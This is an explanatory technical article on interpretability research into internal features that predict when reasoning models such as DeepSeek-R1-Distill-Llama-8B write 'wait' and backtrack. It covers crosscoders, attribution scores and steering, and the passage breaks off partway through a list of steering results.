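# Internal features that predict when a language model will switch into step-by-step reasoning

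## Reasoning cues and the internal signals that come before them

A reasoning model is a language model with further training that makes it write out long reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. A small set of words and phrases, called reasoning cues, marks the trace's start and transitions. "Okay, let me think" opens the trace, and "Wait" or "Alternatively" interrupts it to check a step or try another route. A language model produces text one piece at a time, so something in its internal state must already favour "Wait" before the word appears. Since early 2025, researchers in interpretability (the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs) have tried to find this internal signal, work out which conditions it responds to, and see what happens when they change it.

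### Entering reasoning and turning within it

An invented trace for the question "What is 17 × 24?" might run:

> Okay, let me work this out. 17 times 20 is 340, and 17 times 4 is 64, so the total is 404. Wait, 17 times 4 is 68, not 64. So the total is 408.

The trace contains two switches. At "Okay", the model starts reasoning step by step instead of printing a number immediately. At "Wait", it is already reasoning and returns to a step it has written. Researchers call this second switch backtracking, which includes re-checking earlier work as well as revising or replacing it. The model has only the prompt to go on when it starts reasoning, while backtracking can also depend on everything in the trace so far, including the slip about 64. A mechanism behind one switch need not play any part in the other.

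They also pose different experimental problems. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that more than 95% of English traces from DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, begin with "Okay,". Because this opening nearly always occurs, it gives almost no information about when the model starts to reason. Studying how a model enters reasoning requires one that sometimes reasons and sometimes answers directly. "Wait" is easier to study because it appears at some points within a single trace and not at others.

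*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek took a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text, and rewarded it for correct final answers and for placing its reasoning between set tags. During this training, the count of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as an "aha moment". However, it also doubled the maximum response length at about step 8,200, and responses then grew sharply longer, so the timing of the spike is hard to interpret.

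*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that the same base model already wrote "Aha" and "wait" in some of its answers to 500 mathematics questions before any reward training. Such reflection became more frequent after that training, but it did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. A cue is therefore only a rough marker of useful checking, since a model can write "Wait" and change nothing, or correct itself without writing the word.

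DeepSeek also made distilled models by training smaller base models on 800,000 examples to imitate the large model's written reasoning. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, started as the base model Llama-3.1-8B. The two models share an architecture and differ only in the later training, so researchers can compare them to study what that training added.

### What a model computes before it writes a word

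A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. "Wait" and "wait" are different tokens, so anyone measuring the probability of the word has to add up the probabilities of several spellings.

Between input and output, each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, that passes through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds something to it. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token on its own. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, slightly simplified, the vector $x^l$ at layer $l$ becomes

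$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \mathrm{attn}(x^{l}) + \mathrm{ffn}\big(x^{l} + \mathrm{attn}(x^{l})\big).$$

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into one score (a logit) per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. In the largest version of GPT-2, the vector has 1,600 entries and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Because each layer only adds to the vector, the final vector is a sum of contributions, and one can estimate how much each contribution raised or lowered a given token's logit. In the trace above, the vector to inspect is the one on the full stop after "404".

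Single entries of these vectors, or single neurons, rarely mean anything tidy. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their explanation is that networks pack in more concepts than they have neurons, by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. They call such a direction a feature and write an activation vector as

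$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature is active on this input, and $b$ is a constant offset.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns this decomposition. Its encoder computes the feature activations and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

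ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|f(x)\|_1$. The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The other penalises total activity, which pushes most features to zero on any one input. Without that pressure the problem has no definite answer, since a dictionary with more directions than the vector has entries can rebuild the same vector in endlessly many ways. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons, and dictionaries for larger models commonly have 16 to 128 times as many features as the vector has entries. (A crosscoder applies the same method to two models at once.)

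This objective does not refer to reasoning or to what the model does next. People label features afterwards, with terms such as "backtracking", usually by reading the texts on which a feature is most active. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are really built out of features or features are a convenient description.

### Finding, reading and changing a direction

Computing a difference-of-means direction takes less compute than training a dictionary. The direction is the difference between the average activations on text that shows some behaviour and the average on a comparison set. It reflects whatever separates the two sets, so if every passage in one set contains the word "wait", the direction may reflect the word as much as the behaviour.

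A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read some property from a model's activations without changing them. Zhang and colleagues warn that "decodability is not causality", meaning that an accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information but not that the model uses it.

The logit lens reads a vector from a middle layer as if it came from the final one. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, multiplying GPT-2's intermediate vectors by the output matrix to see which tokens ranked highest. The top tokens were nonsense or shallow guesses in early layers, but they often came close to the final prediction long before the last layer. The same method works on a feature's direction. If the top tokens are spellings of "wait", the feature probably promotes the word directly. If the top tokens are uninterpretable, that is weaker evidence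 that it doesn't, because the method fails on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives an example where the logit lens shows nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B.

Steering changes a model's computation by adding a multiple of a direction $v$ to the residual stream as the model writes, replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha v$. The result depends heavily on the strength $\alpha$. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) amplified a feature for hair in one of Google's Gemma 2 models. A well-chosen strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, while a higher one produced "hair hair hair".

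Ablation removes a feature or component by setting it to zero or to its average value. The experimenter then runs the model again, and the fall in the probability of "Wait" measures how much the removed part had contributed on that input. Ablating tens of thousands of features one by one takes a lot of compute, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients first (the estimate is called an attribution score) and ablate only the most promising candidates.

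### Four claims about a feature and a cue

Suppose a researcher reports a feature that "drives" backtracking. That could mean any of four things:

1. The feature is active before the cue.
2. The feature predicts the cue on new text, including places where no cue follows.
3. Turning the feature up produces the behaviour (sufficiency).
4. Removing the feature stops the behaviour (necessity).

It is easy to show that a feature is active before a reasoning cue, but this is weak evidence that the feature predicts the cue. Testing prediction also requires counting the positions where the feature is active but no cue follows. Suppose a 1,000-token trace has 10 tokens that come right before a "Wait", and a feature is active on 9 of those 10 and on 99 of the other 990. Someone who collects only passages that end at "Wait" will find the feature active in 90% of them. But the feature is active at 108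 positions in all, and "Wait" follows at only 9 of them, about 8%.

A feature that predicts a behaviour well may still have no effect on the output. A later layer may cancel it, or it may only reflect what the text already contains. Arad and colleagues found a Gemma 2 feature that responds strongly to the word "primary", and the logit lens on its direction also returns spellings of "primary". Moderate steering with it did nothing noticeable, and strong steering produced "school school school", as if the preceding word had been "primary". The hair feature, by contrast, steered well, although the tokens that activated it were not the ones it promoted. Across 100 randomly chosen features per layer in two Gemma 2 models, the roles of detecting input and affecting output rarely coincided. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports that, across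 several steering methods and tasks, choosing features purely by how well their activity correlates with a behaviour was not the best way to steer towards it.

Steering can push a model's activations to values they never reach in normal use, so successful steering shows that the model responds to a direction, but not that the direction normally triggers the behaviour. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction that reliably makes a reasoning model backtrack when they add it. In unsteered text, the same direction was present in many contexts, including some where no backtracking followed, and backtracking also occurred where the direction was absent. These results are decent evidence that adding the direction is enough to cause backtracking, but poor evidence that its presence predicts backtracking.

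Ablation tests of whether a feature is necessary can also mislead. If a model still backtracks after the feature is ablated, another feature may be doing the same job. If it stops, the ablation may have damaged its writing in general, so the experimenter has to check that the rest of the text has not degraded. Any such finding holds only for the kind of text tested, a condition that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes in its account of what ablation and steering can establish.

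These findings assume a sound measure of reasoning behaviour. Counting the word "wait" is easy, but a model can print it twenty times in a row without checking anything. Some researchers also doubt that so-called reasoning features track more than vocabulary.

### Steering vectors for reasoning behaviours

Early in 2025, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, by Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, started from the behaviours themselves. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o split the traces of distilled DeepSeek models on 500 tasks into passages labelled as initialising, deduction, adding knowledge, testing examples, estimating uncertainty, or backtracking (changing approach). In a separate comparison on 100 tasks, five distilled models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, against 14.4 for five models without the reasoning training, and spent a larger share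 of them on backtracking and uncertainty. To get a direction for each behaviour they wanted to steer, the researchers took the mean activation over its passages and subtracted the mean over the whole dataset. They then chose the layer where a gradient estimate showed the direction had the most influence on the next token (layer 12 in the Llama model), excluding early layers whose directions too closely resembled individual tokens. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking direction raised the share of tokens GPT-4o labelled as backtracking, and subtracting it lowered the share. The uncertainty direction worked in the same way. The additions are evidence that these directions are sufficient to produce the behaviours, though GPT-4o mislabelled some passages, which adds noise. The subtractions don't establish that the directions are necessary, because subtracting a fixed vector can push the model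 towards some opposite state instead of just removing the signal.

The directions also don't show what happens before backtracking starts. Venhoff and colleagues averaged over the labelled passage, up to ten tokens, and the token before it. They included the earlier token to capture the decision to backtrack, but most of each average came from text in which the model was already backtracking, often including the word "Wait". Such a direction could encode the trigger, the backtracking itself, or its typical wording. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) cut the traces off just before "wait" and looked for features on the last remaining token that made the word more or less likely.

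## How a crosscoder finds the features active before "wait"

Troitskii and colleagues wanted a short list of the features that raise or lower the probability of "wait" in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and some idea of which ones the reasoning training had added. A sparse autoencoder for the distilled model would have been enough to produce the list, but they needed a single dictionary of features covering both that model and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, to learn anything about what the training added.

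### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder rebuilds both models' activations from a single list of features. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each model would give two unrelated lists that are difficult to match. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). Troitskii and colleagues gave both models the same text, took the residual stream after layer 15 of each, and trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features on the pairs of vectors.

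Write $a^B$ for the base model's vector at some token and $a^R$ for the reasoning model's vector at the same token. The encoder adds up evidence from both:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^B_{\text{enc}}a^B + W^R_{\text{enc}}a^R + b_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

This gives one activation $f_j$ per feature, which applies to both models. The decoder then uses a separate set of directions for each model:

$$\hat a^B = \sum_j f_j\, d^B_j + b^B, \qquad \hat a^R = \sum_j f_j\, d^R_j + b^R.$$

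So each feature has one activation and two directions. If both models represent a concept in the same way, $d^B_j$ and $d^R_j$ should be similar. If only the reasoning model represents it, $d^B_j$ should shrink towards zero, because the feature does not help reconstruct the base model's vector.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the training loss with its sparsity weight $\lambda$ written out:

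$$L = \|a^B-\hat a^B\|^2 + \|a^R-\hat a^R\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\|d^B_j\| + \|d^R_j\|\big).$$

The two squared errors penalise poor reconstruction of each model's vector. The remaining term penalises activations, as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but first multiplies each one by the lengths of the feature's directions. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty almost to zero by making every activation tiny and every direction long, without making the features any sparser.

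Because the loss adds the two lengths separately, training tends to remove a small direction altogether. For example, if a feature's reasoning direction has length 1, adding a base direction of length 0.1 might help a little with the base model's vector, but it would raise the penalty by 0.1 per unit of activation. If the loss treated the two directions as one long vector instead, the combined length would go from 1 to $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005, and the penalty would rise by only 0.005, a twentieth as much. Removing small directions is useful for anyone who wants features that belong to one model only, but it also causes most of the trouble with interpreting those features.

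### From the cue word to the token before it

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, had already trained crosscoders on distilled models. They compared Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters with the versions DeepSeek distilled from them. Their crosscoders also had 32,768 features and were trained on 200 million tokens of DeepSeek-R1's traces and related data, plus 200 million tokens of general text. Most features were about equally strong in the original and distilled models. Those most specific to the distilled models included some for checking a computation and some for self-reflection, where the model's text acknowledges a possible mistake, often with the word "wait".

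They also ran an ablation on features active on cue words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "Alternatively". They selected frequently active features with a longer direction in the distilled model than in the base model, and set them to zero. The cue word's logit dropped significantly in the distilled model and hardly changed in the base model. This difference is partly due to how the features were selected, because zeroing a feature removes its activation times its direction, which removes more from the model where the direction is longer.

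A bigger problem for anyone studying what triggers a "wait" is that a feature active on the word may only indicate that the word is there. Baek and Tegmark suspected this of the reasoning-related features they found on the base model's side, partly because steering with them did not make the base model correct itself more.

Troitskii and colleagues looked one token earlier. They started from the 500 traces that Venhoff and colleagues released, 193 of which contain "Wait" or "wait", with or without a leading space. They cut the text just before each "wait" that followed some reasoning, which gave 350 subsequences. In the multiplication example from the previous section, the cut would fall after "so the total is 404."

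The final scores are averages over 620 traces, each cut before its first "wait". The paper doesn't explain how these traces relate to the 350 subsequences. Only 193 of the original traces contain the word, so most of the 620 must have come from somewhere else.

These texts all end just before a "wait", so the scores cannot show whether the features predict the word. The average also covers only the first "wait" in each trace, and later checks may happen for different reasons.

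### Scoring every feature at once

To score the features, Troitskii and colleagues needed a single number for how strongly the reasoning model favours the word. They added up the probabilities of all the "wait" tokens:

$$M(x) = \sum_{y\,\in\,Y_{\text{wait}}} p(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the text up to the cut. If the model gives " Wait" a probability of 0.35 and the other variants 0.05 between them, $M$ is 0.40.

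The contribution of feature $j$ is the amount by which $M$ falls when the experimenter sets that feature to zero on the last token and leaves everything else alone:

$$m_j(x) = M(x) - M\big(x \mid f_j \leftarrow 0\big).$$

A positive score means the feature was promoting "wait", and a negative score means it was suppressing the word. Ablating every feature this way takes, for each text, one run of the model on the original and another for each of the 32,768 features, or about 20 million runs over 620 texts.

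A gradient makes this much cheaper. Setting feature $j$ to zero takes the vector $f_j d^R_j$ out of the reasoning model's residual stream. The gradient $\nabla_a M$ gives the slope of $M$ with respect to each entry of that stream. If $M$ were a straight-line function of the residual stream, removing the vector would lower $M$ by exactly

$$\hat m_j(x) = f_j(x)\;\big(d^R_j \cdot \nabla_a M(x)\big).$$

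This is the attribution score. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient. Every feature uses the same gradient, so computing the other 32,767 scores takes only a matrix multiplication.

Here is an invented example with a residual stream of two entries. The gradient is $(0.02, 0.03)$, which means that raising the first entry by one unit raises the probability of "wait" by about 0.02, and raising the second raises it by about 0.03. A feature has the direction $(0.5, 1)$ and an activation of 4. Then

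$$\hat m = 4 \times (0.5\times 0.02 + 1\times 0.03) = 4 \times 0.04 = 0.16.$$

If "wait" had a probability of 0.40, removing the feature should lower it to about 0.24. Another feature, with the direction $(1, -1)$ and an activation of 3, gets $3 \times (0.02 - 0.03) = -0.03$, so removing it should raise the probability to about 0.43.

Troitskii and colleagues averaged these scores over the 620 texts and kept the 50 features with the largest positive contributions (the top features) and the 50 with the most negative (the bottom features). When they later steered with these features, several of the bottom features changed how the model reasoned as well as how soon it wrote "wait".

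An inactive feature scores zero, whatever its direction, so the bottom features must have been active at places where the model still went on to write "wait". A feature that reliably prevents the word would rarely appear in this data, since the texts come only from places where the model wrote it.

### Where the linear estimate fails

The attribution score is calculated as if the slope stayed constant from the feature's actual activation down to zero, which is close enough for small effects. Suppose the probability of "wait" follows an S-shaped curve, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the word's logit relative to the alternatives, and the feature adds a fixed amount to $z$. In the toy example, the probability after removing the feature would then be about 0.255 instead of the estimated 0.24.

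The estimate can be inaccurate for large effects, because the curve is flat near 0 and 1 and steep in the middle. Suppose a feature adds 5 to the logit, and with that feature active the model's probability of writing "wait" is $p = 0.98$. The slope there is only about 0.02, so the estimated contribution is about 0.10. But removing the feature would lower the probability from 0.98 to 0.25, a fall of 0.73. So the estimate can badly understate a feature's effect in the cases where the feature matters most.

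It can also overshoot. At $p = 0.5$ the slope is 0.25, so a feature that adds 4 to the logit gets a score of 1.0, which would imply a probability of minus 0.5 after removal. The true fall is 0.48. (These numbers are also invented, and a real model has many more nonlinear steps between layer 15 and the output.)

These errors distort the exact scores more than the ranking of features within a single text, because a nearly flat curve shrinks all of that text's scores together. They matter more for an average over 620 texts, because texts where the model was undecided will dominate the average and texts where it was nearly certain will contribute very little, even if the same feature was responsible in both.

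Troitskii and colleagues don't report a comparison between the estimate and exact ablation. A comparison limited to the features they kept would have been practical, since ablating 100 features on 620 texts takes 62,000 runs instead of 20 million. Their steering experiments separately test whether the selected features affect the word "wait", but they don't show whether the method missed features that belonged on the list.

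Even exact ablation would miss information that attention blocks above layer 15 bring in from earlier tokens, because both scores cover only the last token. If the model encoded the slip at "17 times 4 is 64" and a later layer retrieved that information directly to predict what follows "404.", neither score would attribute the effect to a feature on the final full stop at layer 15.

### Sorting features by the length of their directions

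With the list in hand, one can ask where its features came from. Since each feature has a direction in each model, the obvious method is to compare the lengths. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write the standard measure as

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\|d^R_j\| - \|d^B_j\|}{\max(\|d^R_j\|, \|d^B_j\|)}\right).$$

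$\Delta$ is 0.5 when a feature's directions in the two models have equal length, 1 when it has no direction in the base model, and 0 when it has no direction in the further-trained model. With lengths of 2 in the reasoning model and 0.1 in the base model, $\Delta$ is 0.975. Minder and colleagues count features from 0 to 0.1 as base-only, from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and from 0.9 to 1 as exclusive to the further-trained model (here, reasoning-only).

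Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative lengths fell into three clear groups, and each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features. But they reported that most of the exclusive features were not immediately interpretable.

Troitskii and colleagues sorted their 100 features in this way. The base and reasoning models shared many of the features on both the top and bottom lists. The bottom list had more reasoning-only features than the top list, and it also had a few base-only features, while the top list had none. The researchers concluded that reasoning training devotes a substantial number of features to suppressing "wait" as well as to promoting it. They also warned readers to take the classification "with a grain of salt" because of Minder and colleagues' findings.

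Minder and colleagues found that a crosscoder with this kind of penalty (an L1 penalty, named for the way it adds up activations) can label a feature as exclusive to one model when both models have it. They describe two ways this happens.

Complete shrinkage makes a feature look specific to the reasoning model when its concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. The loss penalizes even a short base direction so heavily that training sets it to zero, and the base model's share of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

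The other is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a feature). Suppose both models represent doubt by the same direction, of length 1. A crosscoder can use one shared feature with activation $f$, for which the penalty is $f(1+1) = 2f$. Or it can use two features, one with only a base direction and one with only a reasoning direction, each with activation $f$. The penalty is then $f + f = 2f$ and the reconstruction is identical. Because the loss is the same either way, a single concept can appear in the results as a base-only feature and a reasoning-only feature. In a crosscoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, that pointed in nearly the same direction. The features in some pairs were often active together, as expected from decoupling. Those in other pairs were active in different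 contexts, which suggests that the two models sometimes represent a concept in the same way but use it at different times.

### Checking whether a feature is really exclusive

To detect these cases, Minder and colleagues go back to the base model's activations and ask how much of the supposedly exclusive feature they contain. The method, which they call latent scaling, finds the multiple of the feature that best fits the base model's vectors:

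$$\beta^B_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\|\beta f_j(x)\, d^R_j - a^B(x)\big\|^2.$$

The same calculation on the further-trained model's vectors gives $\beta^R_j$, and the ratio $\nu_j = \beta^B_j/\beta^R_j$ measures how exclusive the feature is to the further-trained model. A ratio near 0 means the base model has little or none of the feature, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it about equally. Running the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error distinguishes decoupling, which leaves the concept in the reconstruction, from shrinkage, which leaves it in the error.

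The other remedy is to change the training. A BatchTopK crosscoder drops the penalty on lengths, so keeping a small base direction adds no penalty. Instead, it keeps only a fixed number of the strongest feature activations across each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. Under this limit, representing one concept with two features uses two of the allowed activations instead of one.

The difference was large in all five model pairs that Minder and colleagues tested. The table shows how many features were labelled exclusive to the further-trained model ($\Delta$ of at least 0.9) and what share of those labels were false ($\nu$ above 0.6).

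| Further-trained model | L1: labelled exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B, further reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

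The table does not include the pair that Troitskii and colleagues studied. The Llama-3.1-8B row has the same base model but a chat model in place of the distilled one. The reasoning row compares a distilled DeepSeek model with a version that Nvidia trained further, so both models could already reason at length. Still, Troitskii and colleagues used the L1 penalty, and about half or more of the labels were false in every L1 crosscoder in the table, so I would not put much weight on how many of their 100 features count as reasoning-only.

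This problem does not affect the attribution scores, which depend on the feature's activation and its direction in the reasoning model, not on the length of its direction in the base model. A top feature falsely labeled reasoning-only may still promote "wait" just as strongly, but the false label undermines the inference that reasoning training created it.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether exclusive features account for differences in behaviour. They added selected features to the base Gemma model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the next-token probabilities were to the chat model's. They took the 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta$ in the BatchTopK crosscoder and split them in half by $\Delta$. Near the start of a response, adding the higher half closed 50% of the gap, while adding the lower half closed 6%.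 In the L1 crosscoder, a high $\Delta$ did not predict which features mattered, but ranking its features by latent scaling worked nearly as well as the BatchTopK crosscoder.

A feature that passes these tests may still not be new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept created by training from an old one that the model now uses in different places. This limitation is serious for backtracking, because the reasoning training may have taught the model to use an existing direction at new moments. Ward and colleagues investigated that possibility directly, without a crosscoder.

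### Crosscoders that reserve room for differences

The L1 penalty produces false exclusive features, but crosscoders can also miss real ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs the length penalty twice, once for each model, but it also reduces the error in both. If a feature reduces error by more than its penalty, it therefore has about twice the net benefit when it is shared. When the models have more concepts than the dictionary can hold, shared features take most of the space. An exclusive feature gets a place only if it is active very often, which usually means it mixes several unrelated concepts. In the researchers' crosscoders, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones.

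To solve this, they designated about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features as shared, giving them identical directions in both models and only 10 to 20% of the usual penalty. These features captured much of what the models had in common, and the remaining exclusive features then activated less often and were easier to interpret.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) use a dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. A feature in A's part has no direction in B, so researchers don't have to infer exclusivity from the lengths of the directions afterwards. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, this design recovered more of the truly exclusive ones than earlier crosscoders did, though usually with more false positives. On real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken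 found that most features in the exclusive parts did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a first screening. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), which compares models through their feed-forward blocks, also criticises the method because many features in the exclusive parts turn out to be shared concepts.

The dedicated design may also suit this problem badly, because Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version are a base model and its fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken developed the design for models with different architectures. In preliminary tests on base models and their fine-tuned versions, they ran into "mirror features", where the two models get similar numbers of exclusive features that are active in similar contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen the same pattern.

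Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a variant for such pairs. It adds a term to the loss for the difference between the two models' activations:

$$L_\Delta = \big\|(a^R - a^B) - (W^R_{\text{dec}} - W^B_{\text{dec}})\,z_\Delta\big\|^2.$$

Here $z_\Delta$ contains only the activations of the non-shared features, which make up 80% of the dictionary, so shared features can help reconstruct each model's vector but not the difference between the two. Some of the training text consists of responses that one of the two models wrote to ordinary prompts, which makes differences in their behaviour more common in the data.

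Kassem and colleagues tested the Delta-Crosscoder on ten models fine-tuned to have a narrow peculiarity, such as a false belief about baking cakes. They counted a success when steering and the most strongly activating texts both tied a feature to the peculiarity. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, while the earlier crosscoders they compared it with succeeded on six at most. They also ran it on two identical copies of a Llama model. All the non-shared features had relative lengths between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method correctly showed no difference between the copies.

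Neither of these 2026 studies looked at reasoning cues. DeepSeek's distillation used 800,000 examples and was a much broader change than a false belief about cakes, so ten successes out of ten may not carry over. But the check with identical copies would be easy to repeat for Llama-3.1-8B. Training a Delta-Crosscoder on the base and distilled models could also show whether the reasoning-only features on Troitskii and colleagues' list still appear under a loss that does not push base directions to zero.

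## What the features before "wait" do when turned up or down

Troitskii and colleagues used attribution scores to identify the 50 features that most raise the probability of "wait" (promoters) and the 50 that most lower it (suppressors). These scores measure only the effect on that one word. To find out what the features represent and whether they change the model's reasoning, the researchers read the texts on which each feature is most active, decoded the features with a second prompt, and steered the model with one feature at a time.

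### What the two groups respond to

Troitskii and colleagues ran the crosscoder on 200,000 validation samples and collected the 100 that activated each feature most strongly. The promoters are active mostly on the words "wait" and "But", in passages where the model backtracks or verifies a result. The suppressors are active in more varied places, many of them where the model starts over or wraps up. Feature 1565, for example, is active on full stops at the end of the reasoning, and feature 32252 is active on the final answer in mathematical samples.

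The promoters activate most strongly on the cue word itself, but their scores come from the token before it, where their activations may be much weaker. The strongest examples alone don't show what a feature responds to at that earlier token. It could be responding to doubt about the last step, or just to a sentence ending that "Wait" is likely to follow.

A feature for the end of the reasoning is active just before the model writes "wait", which is often a point where the model could either stop or check again. In the multiplication trace from the first section, the model could have given 404 as its answer after "so the total is 404." A feature that favours stopping there makes "Wait" less likely.

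A feature can suppress "wait" without acting on it directly, because the probabilities of all tokens add up to one. Suppose the model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.40, "Alternatively" 0.20 and everything else 0.40. A feature that raises only the logit of "Alternatively", by 1.5, lowers "Wait" to 0.24. The attribution method would list this feature as a suppressor of "wait", although it promotes another reasoning cue. This could explain why the suppressors are so varied, since many different continuations compete with "wait". The researchers conclude that reasoning training devotes many features to suppressing the word, but some of those features may exist to start other steps and lower "wait" only as a side effect.

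The crosscoder's labels do little to explain these effects. Troitskii and colleagues suggest that the few base-only features, all of them suppressors, lower the probability of "wait" because the base model never learned to write it in such contexts. But they computed the scores in the reasoning model, where a base-only feature can act only through what remains of its direction. Under the cut-off that Minder and colleagues use, that remainder is at most a fifth as long as the direction in the base model. Troitskii and colleagues don't say which labels the features in their steering examples have, so the labels can't show whether reasoning training created the behaviours described below.

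### Decoding the features with a second prompt

A patchscope decodes an internal vector by inserting it into the model's run on an unrelated prompt and reading what the model writes. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, which runs the model on one text and saves the vector at a chosen token and layer. It then runs the model on a second prompt, overwrites the vector at a placeholder token with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers continue. One example inserted vectors from the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into a prompt that asks for descriptions. The vectors from the first two layers produced "Country in the United Kingdom", and the one from layer 6 produced a description of Diana.

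Ghandeharioun and colleagues decode a vector into a single token with a prompt that repeats words, such as "cat cat", and ends with a placeholder where the vector is inserted. The model should then repeat whatever the vector encodes. From layer 10 upwards, this method predicted the eventual output better than the logit lens in the four models they tested. They caution that the later layers can add information, so the inserted vector may not contain everything the model writes.

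Troitskii and colleagues adapted this prompt to the reasoning model. Their version lists the pairs "cat cat", "1135 1135" and "hello hello", starts the model's reasoning with "Okay I need to complete:", repeats the pairs, and ends with a question mark. They inserted each of the 100 features and averaged the resulting next-token probabilities within each group. The promoters raised the probability of "Wait" and related tokens, while the suppressors showed no clear pattern.

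The prompt puts the model in the middle of a reasoning trace, which might by itself make "Wait" more likely. But the same prompt did not produce that result with the suppressors, so the promoters' directions must contribute something. It is less clear how many of them do, because a few features that strongly favour "Wait" could account for the average. Averaging could also hide a pattern among the suppressors. If one favours "Alternatively" and another favours a final answer, their mean will look like noise.

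### Steering from the token before "wait"

Troitskii and colleagues tested steering on a single prompt, "Find three prime numbers that add up to 100." They kept the model's trace up to the token before its first "wait", then steered the model as it continued for up to 200 tokens. Steering each of 100 features at ten strengths (0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5, each positive and negative) gave 1,000 continuations.

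Without steering, the model re-checked a correct answer. It wrote "Wait, but just to make sure there are no other combinations", then reasoned that one of the three primes must be 2 because three odd primes can't add up to an even number. It kept 19 and 79 as the other two.

The researchers scaled every feature's direction to the length of the vector they added it to:

$$a_i \;\leftarrow\; a_i + \alpha\,\frac{\|a_i\|}{\|d^R_k\|}\,d^R_k,$$

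where $a_i$ is the reasoning model's residual stream after layer 15 at token $i$, $d^R_k$ is the direction of feature $k$ in that model, and $\alpha$ is the strength. They applied this to the last token of the kept text and to every new token. At $\alpha = 1$, the added vector is as long as the original one, which is a very large change. At $\alpha = 1.5$, if the two vectors are at right angles, the result has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the feature and only 0.55 with the original activation. The text so far then has less influence on the vector's direction than the feature does.

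The paper shows continuations for four features, three of them suppressors:

- **Feature 188 (suppressor): uncertainty.** At 1.5, the model repeated "I don't know" over and over, first about which primes it needed and then about nothing in particular.
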